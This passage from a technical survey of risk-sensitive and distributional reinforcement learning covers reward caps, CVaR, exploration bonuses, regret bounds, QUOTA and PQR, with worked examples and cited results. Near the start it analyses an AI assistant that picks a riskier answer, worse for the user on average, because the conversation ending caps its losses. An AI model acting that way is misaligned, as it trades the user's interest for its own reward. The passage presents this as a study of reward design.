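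average reward, with losses capped at the budget + average future value if the agent survives

The cap makes very large losses look no worse than moderate ones, which encourages risk. The future value gives the agent a reason to protect its budget.

In their example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who ends the conversation if accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant has one answer left and a budget of 10:

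| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the very detailed answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user on average. With a low budget and many rounds left, it would ask for more detail to build up satisfaction safely. With a large enough budget, it would give the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of all three patterns. The switch to caution may require a long horizon. In one comparison, the agent stopped choosing the risky action only once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

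A larger penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help in the last round, because changing −100 to −1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10. The designer could instead raise the reward from 1 to more than 9 for the neutral outcome of asking for more detail. This increase would have to apply only at low budgets, or the assistant would keep asking for detail when a moderate answer would be better. The reward depends on the outcome and not directly on the action, so the method is reliable only if some action has no outcomes in common with the harmful one.

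The problem would disappear in the last round if the agent's return included the full loss, even after the conversation ended. The moderate answer would then be worth 7 and the very detailed one 4.5. The analysis assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities, has a single resource and plans perfectly, so it shows what such incentives favour but not how often trained systems respond to them.

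### Adding accumulated reward to the state

An agent can follow a rule that depends on past reward if its state includes that reward. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this extra quantity the stock. It begins at a value chosen by the designer, and after each reward the agent updates it by

new stock = (old stock + reward) / gamma

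Without discounting, this is a running total. With discounting, dividing by gamma keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which are now discounted from the present moment instead of from the start.

The agent also needs a utility to apply to the stock plus the future return, because seeing the stock doesn't change its goal. In the coin toss, an agent that knows its wealth but maximises average wealth still stakes everything. To maximise the utility, Ávila Pires and colleagues use distributional dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates the return distribution for each combination of state and stock and picks the action with the best utility. Ordinary dynamic programming does the same with average returns.

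Some utilities can be optimised without the stock. Under an exponential utility without discounting, past reward multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, for undiscounted tasks of limited length, only exponential and linear utilities can be optimised in this way from the original state alone.

The stock also makes it possible to optimise CVaR, the average of the worst given fraction of returns, using a result from 2011 by Bäuerle and Ott. For the worst fraction q, CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds k, of

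k − (1/q) × average shortfall below k

The risky action from the first section returns 10 nine times in ten and −40 otherwise. For the worst fifth of returns, the best threshold k is 10. The shortfall is 50 one time in ten, so its average is 5, and the CVaR is 10 − 5 × 5 = −15, as before. Once k is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall. If its stock starts at −k, the stock always tracks how far the agent is from the threshold.

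Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network agent on four-by-four grids. In one task, a safe goal gave a reward of 1 and a risky goal gave 3, but the cells around the risky goal gave −2 with a probability of one half. The researchers trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained version at several risk levels without retraining. Each level set the fraction of worst returns whose average, the CVaR, the agent optimised. The agent went to the safe goal when this fraction was small and reached the risky goal more often as the fraction grew.

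Some episodes ended with a return of zero, a poor result at every level of risk. The researchers attribute this to estimation errors that made all actions look equally good, so the agent chose at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by gamma made its negative stock more negative, until no future reward could make up for it.

Another task offered a path that gave a reward of 1 at each of three steps and a riskier path that gave 1.5 or nothing at each step, with equal probability. When set to maximise the average of the best 1 per cent of returns, the agent got the highest possible return in about one episode in eight, as expected on the risky path. When set to be almost risk-neutral, it averaged 2.6 out of a possible 2.99. In a task where it had to collect a reward of at least 1 and finish quickly, it took 11.6 steps on average, although 8 were enough. The agent's behaviour therefore changed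 in the right direction with its objective, but was often suboptimal even in these tiny environments. Training also depended on starting with many different values of the stock, so that the agent learned what to do for each.

### Choosing the right utility or crash penalty

Defenders of expected-value maximisation can reply that these examples use the wrong utility. If a return of 11 is less than twice as good as a return of 5, the score should reflect that, and the agent can then maximise the average score. Similarly, if the penalty for a crash reflects how bad it is, the average return will take it into account.

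This reply is largely correct once the state includes accumulated reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn many utilities into ordinary rewards. Without discounting, each step's reward is

utility of the new stock − utility of the old stock

These differences add up to the change in utility over the whole run, so maximising their average also maximises average utility. The logarithmic reward in the coin toss has this form. With discounting, the method works only for utilities that respond suitably to rescaling.

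Some goals cannot be expressed as an average utility. For example, a designer might consider every policy with a chance of a negative return equally unacceptable, whether that chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Distributional dynamic programming with a stock can still optimise this goal in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

Even when a suitable utility exists, designers have to find it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked reward functions from published research on learning to drive. For nine of these functions, they could compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

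They then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. At the indifference point, p is the probability of a successful trip for which

return when parked = p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash halfway

The number of successful trips per crash is then p/(1 − p), and each crash adds half a trip, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

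Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful trip of 10 kilometres scores 100 and a crash scores −400. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when the probability of a successful trip is 0.8. That is four successful trips per crash, or 45 kilometres per collision if the crash happens halfway through a trip. A designer who wanted at least a million kilometres per collision would need about 100,000 successful trips per crash, so the crash score would have to be about −10 million.

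None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Knox and colleagues estimate that even the strictest would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver has. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The rewards come from research projects from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show what companies use in cars today.

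Risk aversion can't fix the seven reward functions that score a crash above staying parked. If a successful trip scores higher than a crash, both outcomes of driving beat staying parked, so even an agent that considers only the worst outcome will drive. The agent needs a different reward function or a separate estimate of the danger, which a later section covers.

A large penalty can also make learning harder. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should stay parked, and then never get the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves, so that the final goal stays the same.

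Even a well-chosen penalty for crashing doesn't affect the average if none of the trips being averaged includes a crash. Similarly, a small sample can miss the rare −40 from the first section.

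## Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance

A small sample can hide a rare disaster or make a good action look bad. More tries would correct either mistake, because both reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, but they wouldn't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. An agent that seeks out epistemic uncertainty goes where it can learn, while one that seeks out variation in returns, whatever its cause, may spend its time on actions that are merely noisy.

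*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between ignorance and chance with boxes of coloured marbles. One box always pays 0, and another pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. In a harder version, the player doesn't know what some of the marbles are worth. An agent that maximises its average return assigns probabilities to the unknown values, averages over them, and treats the result like known odds. That is reasonable for a single draw. With many draws, the box with unknown values becomes more attractive, because the player can keep choosing it if it turns out to be good and leave it if it doesn't. Once the player knows what every marble is worth, the only uncertainty left is which marble will be drawn.

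### A second try after one failure

In the earlier two-action example, with a sure 0.5 from A and a 60 per cent chance of 1 from B, suppose again that the agent initially considers every success rate for B equally likely and that its first try fails. The probability that B's success rate is at most p is now

1 − (1 − p)²

The mean of this distribution is one third, but its 90th percentile is 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, so an optimistic agent that values B at this percentile tries it again. The percentile falls to 0.54 after a second failure in a row and to 0.44 after a third, when the agent stops trying B.

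Three failures at the start happen in 6.4 per cent of runs. Later bad luck can also push the percentile below 0.5. In total, the agent abandons B in about 13 per cent of runs, compared with two thirds for the greedy agent. To rule out permanently abandoning B, the agent has to use a slowly increasing percentile as the number of steps grows, so that it eventually returns to actions it has abandoned.

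This kind of optimism fades as the agent gathers data. After 600 successes in 1,000 tries, the 90th percentile is 0.62, close to the true rate of 0.6. If B succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, the same number of tries would lower the percentile to a little over 0.4, and the agent would prefer A.

### A noise trap

Now suppose one action always gives a return of 0.5 and a noisy action gives 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The noisy action has an average return of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the agent scores each action by its average return plus the standard deviation of its returns, the noisy action scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.5.

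More data can't correct this mistake. The agent's estimates of the noisy action's mean and standard deviation, both 0.4, only become more accurate, so it keeps taking the worse action and loses 0.1 reward per step. An agent that maximises an exponential utility of the returns makes the same mistake once the parameter beta is above about 1.3. At a beta of 6, this utility assigns the noisy action a value of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the better action.

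A useful bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is about an action's average reward. After n tries, the standard error of the noisy action's sample average is 0.4/√n. If that sample average is close to 0.4, adding one standard error keeps the noisy action ahead for only about 16 tries.

Distributional agents are prone to the noise trap because their critic already estimates how much returns vary, which makes that spread a convenient exploration bonus. Early in training, the spread also reflects ignorance, because the quantile estimates are still moving away from their starting values. The agent can't tell from the spread alone how much of it will disappear with more data.

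### A bonus that shrinks on a schedule

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to use the estimated spread without repeatedly favouring noisy actions. They first showed the problem in a ten-action bandit, where the best action had a standard deviation of 1 and the other nine had 5. An agent with a constant bonus for the standard deviation kept choosing the noisier actions. Shrinking the bonus over time greatly improved its performance.

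Their full method, decaying left truncated variance (DLTV), scores an action by

average return + c √(log t / t) × s

where t is the number of steps so far, c is a constant and s measures the spread of the better half of the returns. With N quantile estimates for the action,

s² = (1/2N) × sum of (quantile − median)² over the quantiles above the median

For a symmetric distribution, s is half the standard deviation, but for a lopsided one it can be far from half. The risky action from the first section, which returns 10 nine times in ten and −40 otherwise, has a standard deviation of 15. Its median and every quantile above it are 10, so s is 0. If the signs of both returns are reversed, the standard deviation is still 15, but s is 11.2 because the rare outcome is now a gain. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to explore actions that might bring large gains but gives it no reason to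 investigate possible large losses.

Mavrin and colleagues report that, in a second bandit with lopsided rewards, this upper-half bonus clearly beat one based on the whole variance. That result is hard to explain from their description. The best action had a long tail of bad rewards and the others had long tails of good ones, so the upper-half bonus should have favoured the worse actions.

The shrinking multiplier does end the noise trap, but how soon depends strongly on the constant c. With an ordinary standard deviation and c = 1, the noisy action stays ahead until 0.4 √(log t / t) falls below 0.1, at step 68. Mavrin and colleagues set c to 50 on Atari, and with that value the trap would last for about 527,000 steps. That is still only about 5 per cent of the 10 million steps for which their agents trained.

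The schedule has its own weakness, because t counts all the agent's steps. Standard optimistic bandit methods use a bonus proportional to √(log t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. If the agent tries an action once and then ignores it, the standard factor grows to 2.6 by step 1,000, and the agent eventually tries the action again. The DLTV factor with c = 1 shrinks to 0.08 by the same step, although the agent has learned nothing more about the action. DLTV's bonus can therefore become too small before the agent has explored properly. The next section describes an alternative, which is to vary the level of risk at random during training.

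On 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, DLTV collected on average 483 per cent more reward over the course of training than the ordinary quantile agent, which explored with epsilon-greedy. It did better on 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. The 483 per cent average exaggerates the typical gain, because a game in which the ordinary agent scores almost nothing can contribute a very large percentage, but the median score relative to humans also improved. Keeping the multiplier constant made performance much worse on *Venture*, one of the games with the largest gains. This supports shrinking the bonus over time, but only one game was tested this way.

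### Exploration and caution in a driving simulator

Mavrin and colleagues also trained agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had to drive to a destination, choosing at each step among seven combinations of steering and throttle. It received a reward of −1 for any infraction, such as a collision or driving on the wrong side of the road, and a small positive reward for progress. DLTV reached nearly the best safety reward about twice as fast as the ordinary quantile agent, which did no better than DQN.

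A separate test of the model trained with DLTV compared choosing actions by the average return with choosing them by the 0.1 quantile, over 1,000 driving episodes each.

| Result | Choosing by average | Choosing by one-tenth quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 98.7 km | 104.7 km |
| Distance per entry into the opposite lane | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance per collision with a static object | 3.54 km | No collisions |
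| Distance per collision with a car | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Distance per collision with a pedestrian | 16.4 km | 52.3 km |
| Average impact of a collision with a car | 1,079 | 497 |

Choosing by the low quantile improved most of these measures, but it more than doubled the rate of collisions with cars. The distances imply about 150 car collisions instead of 64, and about 152 collisions of all kinds instead of 98. The average car collision was less than half as severe, so the combined impact of all collisions fell by about a tenth. The pedestrian figures imply two collisions instead of six, too few to show much.

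The reward helps explain why this caution had such mixed results. Every infraction reduced the reward by 1, which gave the critic no basis for rating a collision with a pedestrian as worse than driving on the pavement. The test did not measure the effect of exploration, because both drivers used the same trained model. Optimism sped up learning in the first experiment, while choosing cautiously among known returns changed the driving in the second.

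### Risk-seeking only about ignorance

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the objective itself. Their agent keeps a set of possible models of the environment, with a probability for each. With a utility function U, it can be sensitive to chance by maximising

the average over models of [the average of U(return) in that model]

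or to its own ignorance by maximising

the average over models of U(average return in that model)

In the second objective, the agent averages out chance within each model before it applies the utility, so its attitude to risk applies only to disagreement between models. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use the exponential utility U(x) = exp(beta x)/beta, with which the agent seeks epistemic uncertainty if beta is positive and avoids it if beta is negative.

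At a beta of 6, this objective gives the right behaviour in both of the small examples. After one failure, B is worth

(1/6) log E[exp(6p)]

where E averages over the possible success rates p. The result is about 0.515, just enough for the agent to prefer B to the sure 0.5. In the noise trap, once the agent knows the probabilities, it has only one model left, with an average return of 0.4 for the noisy action. It then chooses the sure 0.5 at any value of beta.

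In principle, an agent can explore well without seeking risk. It could compare every possible plan for acting and learning, including how it would respond to each result, and choose the one with the highest average return. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis point out that the number of such plans grows exponentially with the length of the task, so exact calculation is usually impossible. Valuing epistemic uncertainty directly takes less computation, but beta then has to approximate how useful the information will be later.

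For small environments, their algorithm keeps separate action values for each model. In each state, it picks the action with the highest average utility across the models, then updates every model's values assuming the agent will follow this shared policy. For continuous environments, they use a policy-gradient version.

The experiments mostly tested avoidance of epistemic uncertainty. In one task, the agent moved along a chain towards a large reward and sometimes fell back to the start. When the chain was the same in every episode, all the methods, including the risk-neutral ones, found the same behaviour. In a harder version, each episode used a different chain and the agent didn't know which one it was in, so it started every episode partly ignorant. Only the method that was cautious about epistemic uncertainty found a good risk-averse policy in this version. These results support separating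 the two kinds of uncertainty, but they don't show that a positive beta speeds up exploration. A later section covers similar caution about ignorance in a real vehicle.

### Choosing the amount of optimism automatically

A fixed beta can be too small to overcome an unlucky start or so large that the agent explores for longer than it needs to. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, Brendan O'Donoghue lets the agent adjust this setting as it learns. He uses a parameter tau equal to 1/beta. If the agent's belief about an average reward is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation sigma, the exponential utility of that belief is

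m + sigma²/(2 tau)

The method adds this uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward at every step, together with tau times the entropy, or spread, of the policy. The objective for a whole episode is

estimated average return + average sum over steps of [sigma²/(2 tau) + tau × entropy]

The policy is adjusted to make this as large as possible, while tau is adjusted to make it as small as possible.

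For a given policy, the best tau is

tau = √(total sigma² / (2 × total entropy))

so the agent becomes less optimistic and acts less randomly as its uncertainty shrinks. In the noise trap, assume that the agent estimates the noisy action's average at 0.4 and is uncertain about it by 0.4/√n after n tries. Solving the game for this one decision, the agent takes the noisy action about half the time after 10 tries, 4.5 per cent of the time after 100, and practically never after 1,000. The noise slows learning down but doesn't attract the agent permanently.

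O'Donoghue shows that the regret in an episode is at most the sum of two quantities. One is the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy for the optimistic objective, and the other is the amount of optimism in that objective. Improving the policy reduces the gap, and adjusting tau reduces the optimism. If the agent solves the game exactly in every episode, its total regret over T steps is at most of the order of

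sigma₀ √(S A T)

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and sigma₀ is the initial uncertainty. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero. This is ordinary regret, measured by average return and averaged over the environments that the agent initially considers possible. The proof assumes that the bonuses are large enough to keep the objective optimistic, which for bounded rewards means a sigma₀ proportional to the length of an episode.

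The practical algorithm takes gradient steps instead of solving the game, and O'Donoghue gives no regret guarantee for it. The algorithm estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among ten reward predictors. In DeepSea, the grid with a reward at the end of a long chain of correct moves, it solved depths up to 100 with no clear loss of performance. An ordinary actor-critic agent reached a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. An agent with a simple bonus proportional to sigma reached about 50, although it used the same uncertainty estimates and O'Donoghue had tuned the size of its bonus.

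Adjusting tau during training also made the method more reliable. One fixed value of tau did equally well on DeepSea, but slightly changing that value made performance much worse. When tau was adjusted during training, the method worked from a wide range of starting values.

The method still depends on good estimates of uncertainty. When O'Donoghue let the agent train repeatedly on stored experience, the ten predictors came to agree although the agent had gathered no new data, and the agent performed worse than it did without stored experience. Adding a fixed random error to each stored reward, different for each predictor, kept them from agreeing too soon. The agent then needed about a quarter of the data but was slightly less dependable, reaching the goal at depth 100 in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 99 without stored experience.

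On 57 Atari games, the method matched the best median score of a comparable actor-critic agent in about 1.8 times fewer frames. It did better on four of seven hard-to-explore games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. O'Donoghue had tuned the shared settings for the other agent, which makes the comparison more convincing. The good results on DeepSea show that the agent can plan its exploration over many steps, but they don't test whether it can resist noise, because DeepSea has no random rewards or slips. O'Donoghue suggests using a separate tau for each state and action as a next step.

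### What it costs to learn a risk-sensitive objective

Some agents are meant to be sensitive to chance even after they have finished learning. For these, researchers measure regret by the risk-sensitive objective, and it can be much harder to keep low. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, studied the exponential utility of the total reward in episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They proved that, in the worst case and over enough episodes, the regret of any algorithm is at least of the order of

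((exp(|beta| H/2) − 1)/|beta|) × √(T log T)

where T is the total number of steps. The cost is exponential in both the strength of the attitude to risk and the length of an episode.

The proof uses two actions that each give a reward of H with a tiny probability and otherwise nothing. With a beta of 1 and an H of 10, one action might give the reward with probability exp(−10), or about once in 22,000 tries. Its average return is only 0.00045, but the exponential utility gives the reward a weight of exp(10), which cancels out its rarity and makes the action worth log 2, or about 0.69. An action with twice the chance of a reward is worth about 1.10. The difference is large on this scale, but the agent needs about 22,000 tries on average to see a single reward from the first action, and it needs to see several to tell the two actions apart. At an H of 20, the corresponding reward comes about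 once in 485 million tries.

Risk-averse agents have the same difficulty with rare disasters. If each action almost always yields a reward of H and very occasionally yields zero, a strongly negative beta makes the value depend on the rare zero. These are worst cases, and an environment without rare extreme returns may be far easier to learn.

The algorithms in the 2020 paper explore by making optimistic estimates where they have little data, whatever the sign of beta. They estimate the average of exp(beta × return) and adjust it by a bonus that shrinks with experience. They add the bonus when beta is positive and subtract it when beta is negative, because with a negative beta a smaller exponential means a better return. An agent can therefore be averse to chance while being optimistic about what it has yet to learn. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*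 later used this combination with CVaR.

The first upper bounds for these algorithms were far above the lower bound. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced an extra factor of exp(|beta| H²) to the way the earlier analysis carried errors from one step to the next. It allowed an error to grow by exp(|beta| H) at each of H steps. By working with the exponentials directly, Fei and colleagues showed that, for a positive beta, an error grows at each step only by exp(beta × reward). The rewards in an episode add up to at most H, so the total growth is at most exp(beta H). They also made the bonus smaller towards the end of an episode, when less reward is still at stake. The better of their two bounds is of the order of

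((exp(|beta| H) − 1)/(|beta| H)) × √(H³ S A K)

for K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With a beta of 0.1 and 20 steps, the first factor is 3.2, while the extra factor in the older bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Even the improved bound can be too loose to be useful. The objective always lies between 0 and H, so an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most H per episode. With a beta of 1 and 10 steps, the bound falls below H per episode only after nearly 50 million episodes for each combination of state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms.

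Objectives that reweight quantiles put a limit on how much a rare outcome can count. In the CVaR of the worst tenth of returns, no outcome gets more than ten times its ordinary weight, however bad it is. If L is the largest such weight and returns lie between 0 and H, then n samples of an action are enough, with 95 per cent probability, to estimate its value to within

1.36 L H/√n

This follows from a standard limit on how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. An optimistic bandit agent that uses such a margin as its bonus has regret of order at most L H √(A T), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to L and H instead of exponentially. It is still high for very small fractions of the worst returns, since L is 100 for the worst hundredth. Regret is higher in tasks with many steps, because the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state and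 keep track of the reward it has collected.

All these bounds for risk-sensitive objectives compare the agent with the best policy under the same objective, so they don't show that a risk-seeking agent will find the policy with the highest average return. In the noise trap, under an exponential utility with a beta of 6, the noisy action is worth 0.69 and the sure one 0.5. An agent that always takes the noisy action therefore has zero regret by that measure, but loses 0.1 of average return at every step.

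## Acting at several levels of risk during training

An agent that always gives extra weight to good outcomes can fall into the noise trap, and one that always gives extra weight to bad outcomes may never try a risky action that is better on average. One way to avoid both problems is to vary the level of risk while the agent gathers data. The goal is still to learn the policy with the highest average return.

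Suppose a critic describes each of three actions by four equally weighted quantiles:

| Action | Quantiles | Average | Worst half | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A maximum-reward policy always takes B. An agent that puts more weight on the low quantiles takes A, and one that puts more weight on the high quantiles takes B. An agent that draws the four weights at random, with every combination equally likely, takes B 59 per cent of the time and A 41 per cent. It never takes C, because C scores 3 under any weights and A scores 4. An epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1 takes C about once in thirty steps, and each time it earns 1.5 less on average than it would from B.

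Skipping C saves reward only if the estimates are right. Suppose C really returns 3 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise. Its average is then 6.7, which makes it the best action. An agent that has only seen 3s estimates all four of C's quantiles as 3, and no weighting of those quantiles will make it try C again. The epsilon-greedy agent would get the 40 about once in 300 steps.

The earlier example, with a sure reward of 0.5 and an action that gives a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of tries, shows the same problem. If the agent's quantiles reflect only the returns it has seen, one failure at the start makes it drop the better action for good. After a first success, some weights will always favour that action, so the agent keeps returning to it as long as the weights keep varying. It therefore loses the better action in 40 per cent of runs, compared with two thirds for the greedy agent and 13 per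 cent for the optimistic one. Neural networks start with random estimates and generalise between states, so they don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Still, changing the level of risk can only re-rank actions using the critic's existing estimates.

### Quantile levels as options

*QUOTA* (Zhang, Mavrin and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent learn which level of risk to act on. It motivates this with two chains of states. In each state, the agent can move left, towards a reward of 10 at the far end, or go up, which ends the episode.

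In the first chain, each move left gives a random reward that averages 0, and going up gives exactly 0. Until the agent has reached the end, both actions have the same average, so an agent that compares only averages has no reason to keep moving left. A high quantile of the reward for moving left is above 0, so an optimistic agent moves left. In the second chain, each move left gives a reward of −0.1, and going up gives the random reward. An optimistic agent now prefers going up, while a pessimistic one avoids that risk by moving left.

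Zhang and colleagues tested small agents with three quantiles per action. The optimistic agent found the best policy fastest in the first chain but did poorly in the second as the chain grew longer. The pessimistic agent did the reverse. Agents that acted on the average were slow in both chains, and QUOTA came close to the better of the optimistic and pessimistic agents in each.

In both chains, however, the noise is unrelated to the reward at the end. Optimism helps in the first chain because the noisy action happens to lead toward the goal. If the noise were on the other action, the ranking would reverse. The chains give a good reason to try several attitudes to risk, but not to think that the spread of returns shows where a reward is hidden.

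QUOTA divides the N quantiles of each action into M windows of equal size. Each window defines an option, which is a way of acting that the agent can keep up for several steps:

score of an action under option j = average of its quantiles in window j

In the three-action example with two windows, the low option takes A and the high option takes B. The agent follows its current option, apart from occasional random actions. At each step, with a small probability b, it reconsiders which option to follow. When it does, it picks an option at random with a probability that shrinks during training, and otherwise picks the option with the highest estimated value.

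The agent updates two sets of estimates. The quantiles follow the ordinary rule, with the next action chosen by its average return, so the level of risk affects only which data the agent collects. The value of an option moves towards

reward + gamma × [(1 − b) × next value of the same option + b × next value of the best option]

This target measures how much reward an option brings, not what the agent learns while following it. An option that leads to a useful discovery therefore looks valuable only once the discovery starts to bring reward.

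Zhang and colleagues tested QUOTA on 49 Atari games, using 200 quantiles divided into ten windows. They set b to 0.01, so the agent reconsidered its option about once in 100 steps. They trained three agents per game for 160 million frames each. The first baseline was the quantile agent of Dabney and colleagues with epsilon-greedy exploration. QUOTA also picks some options at random, so they added a second baseline with more random actions. The table counts games in which the scores differed by more than 3 per cent.

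| Comparison | QUOTA better | QUOTA worse |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile agent, final score | 23 | 14 |
| Quantile agent, total reward during training | 21 | 13 |
| Quantile agent with more random actions, final score | 27 | 14 |
| Quantile agent with more random actions, total reward | 42 | 5 |

If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 14 would happen nearly one time in five. The 42 to 5 result is less convincing than it looks, because the second baseline's epsilon fell from 1 to 0 over the whole of training, so about half of its actions were random. Random actions lose a lot of reward, whereas a random option still takes an action that looks best by some quantile. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that adding random actions alone isn't enough to match QUOTA.

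An agent controlling a simulated robot with continuous actions can't compare every action, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate actor for each window and one more for the average. Over five runs per task, QUOTA did better than both baselines in five of six tasks. In another six tasks, the results varied too much between runs to compare the methods. The agent rarely gave its highest option value to the actor that maximised the average.

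### Random weights that become equal

Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, replace the learned choice of a level with a random one. Their method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), draws new quantile weights at every step and gradually makes them more equal. The agent first draws N random numbers x₁ to x_N that are at least 0 and add up to 1. It then computes

weight i = max(1 + delta × (N xᵢ − 1), 0)

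and rescales the weights so that they average 1. All actions share the same weights, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted average. The setting delta controls the distortion and shrinks with the number of steps t:

delta = delta₀ / t^1.001

In the three-action example, suppose the draw always puts all its weight on one of the four quantiles, chosen evenly. For a delta between 0 and 1, an action's score is then

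(1 − delta) × average + delta × chosen quantile

If delta is above 0.2, B loses to A whenever the draw picks 0 or 2, so the agent takes A half the time. Between 0.11 and 0.2, B loses only when the draw picks 0, so the agent takes A a quarter of the time. Below 0.11, the agent always takes B, the action with the highest average, so it stops trying A while its weights are still slightly unequal.

With 200 quantiles, a typical draw puts most of its weight on about ten, scattered over all levels. Unlike a QUOTA window, a single draw can therefore favour both low and high quantiles. At a delta of 1, a draw typically moves an action's score by about 0.3 standard deviations of that action's returns.

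The update moves each quantile towards

reward + gamma × the matching quantile of the next state and chosen action

The random weights determine the next action here too, but the target uses the unweighted quantiles. The critic therefore learns an ordinary return distribution for a slightly randomised policy, and the distortion doesn't build up from one step to the next.

### What the convergence proof covers

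Cho and colleagues prove that the estimated averages converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy if the limits on the distortion add up to a finite number. If reweighting changes any action's score by at most d, the chosen action's average can be at most 2d below the best one. With exact updates of every state and action, the largest error in the averages then obeys

new error ≤ gamma × (old error + 2d)

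Since gamma is below 1, old errors fade, and the estimates converge whenever d goes to zero. The limits don't need a finite sum, so the published condition is stricter than necessary when updates are exact.

In practice, the condition hardly restricts the schedule either. The sum of 1/t is infinite and the sum of 1/t^1.001 is finite, but about half of the second sum comes after step 10³⁰⁰, so no training run is long enough to distinguish the two schedules. For Atari, delta started at a million. If t counts the agent's decisions, with four frames per decision, delta stays above 1 for about the first million decisions and falls to roughly 0.08 by the end of training, at 50 million frames.

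Cho and colleagues compared schedules only on *Pong*. Agents settled on worse policies when delta was constant or shrank like √(log t / t), which breaks their condition. Agents that always gave all the extra weight to the highest quantile learned quickly at first but stopped short of the top score. Only PQR reached it reliably. Cho and colleagues conclude that their condition is nearly as loose as it can be. The simpler argument above contradicts this for exact updates. A slower schedule also leaves more distortion at any moment, which could explain the worse scores. The results do support shrinking the distortion quickly in *Pong*.

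The proof assumes that every state and action gets updated in every round. It shows that random weights don't change the final answer once the agent has the data. But the agent may not collect that data, as the example of the unseen 40 shows.

### Random weights against fixed optimism

Cho and colleagues built a small chain environment to show the problem with constant optimism. Two moves to the left lead to a reward of about 10, and two moves to the right lead to about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, averaging 9. The agent also has several actions that do nothing. They compared methods including DLTV, in which Mavrin and colleagues add a shrinking bonus for the spread of the better returns, and a variant that multiplies this bonus by a new random number at every step. The number is as likely to be negative as positive, so the variant is optimistic half the time and pessimistic the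 other half.

The table shows how often each agent took the best action in a run of 20,000 steps, as the two possible rewards on the right moved further apart.

| Rewards on the right | Quantile agent | DLTV | DLTV with random bonus | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,344 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,507 | 15,142 |
| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 13,404 | 14,354 |

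DLTV did worse than epsilon-greedy exploration, and the gap widened as noise increased. Randomising the bonus alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so most of the benefit here came from sometimes seeking risk and sometimes avoiding it, not from PQR's way of weighting quantiles.

The test also put DLTV at a strong disadvantage. Cho and colleagues set its constant to 50. At that value, with accurate estimates, the bonus for the 5-or-13 side outweighs the difference in averages for more than 100,000 steps, over five times the length of the test. They also tried constants from 1 to 5,000 and measured how closely each agent's estimate matched the true return distribution. PQR was much less sensitive to its starting value than either version of DLTV. A weighted average of quantiles stays between the lowest and highest quantiles however large delta is, whereas a bonus has no such limit.

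PQR and the randomised DLTV also beat the other agents in *LunarLander*, a landing game in which the initial push and the engines are random and the agent loses 100 points for crashing.

### The Atari results

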